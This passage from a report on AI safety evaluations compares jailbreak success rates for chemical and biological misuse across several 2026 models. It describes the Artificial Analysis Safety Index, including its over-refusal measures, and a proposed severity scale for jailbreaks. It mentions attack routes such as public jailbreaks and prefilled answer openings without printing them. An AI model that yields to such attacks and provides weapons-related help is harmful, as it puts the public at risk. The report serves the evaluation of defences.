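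Gray Swan builds private benchmarks from attacks used in its competitions, which makes it easier to compare new models. The table gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds against each of three models released in November 2026. The last column applies the formula for repeated attempts, which probably overstates the risk because some requests are harder than others.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | At least one biological success in ten attempts, if independent |
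|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% |

All three models did worse on biological misuse than on chemical misuse, whereas biology was the best-protected domain for Grok and Gemini on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The two evaluations tested different models and defined success differently. A filter could prevent any single attack from working across a whole domain and still let through an occasional answer.

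### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines results on ordinary requests, jailbreaks and over-refusal into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five component tests. Four are versions of public evaluations: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and tests whether models still refuse under common jailbreaking techniques.

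The public evaluations measure different things. OR-Bench measures over-refusal. Scale AI designed FORTRESS to measure both over-refusal and compliance with malicious requests, with a focus on threats to national security and public safety. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons, offensive hacking and child abuse, and leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement.

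For each type of harm, the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. A model that refuses everything can't get a top score, although it could on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The adversarial part is closer to FAR.AI's static attacks than to Gray Swan's competition, and Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques in later versions.

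A combined score can hide the gap between a model's typical-case and adversarial performance. Suppose, for simplicity, that all five tests counted equally. A model that scored 99% on the four public tests and 1% on the adversarial one would average 79%, about the same as a model that scored 79% on everything. The first model would be very safe for ordinary users but nearly defenceless against common jailbreaks, much like Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek-V4-Pro in FAR.AI's tests.

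Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without separate safety filters. This puts open models at a disadvantage compared with versions that companies serve with filters, but it is a fair test of misuse because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. A shared scale would be useful because a success rate does not measure how serious an attack is. The public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the prefilled opening for Kimi K3.1 Pro both succeeded on nearly every request, but the jailbreak needs only an ordinary prompt, while the prefilled opening requires control over the start of the model's answer. Many of the successes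 in Gray Swan's competition may be less serious than either, if each produced a single harmful answer and would not work on other requests.
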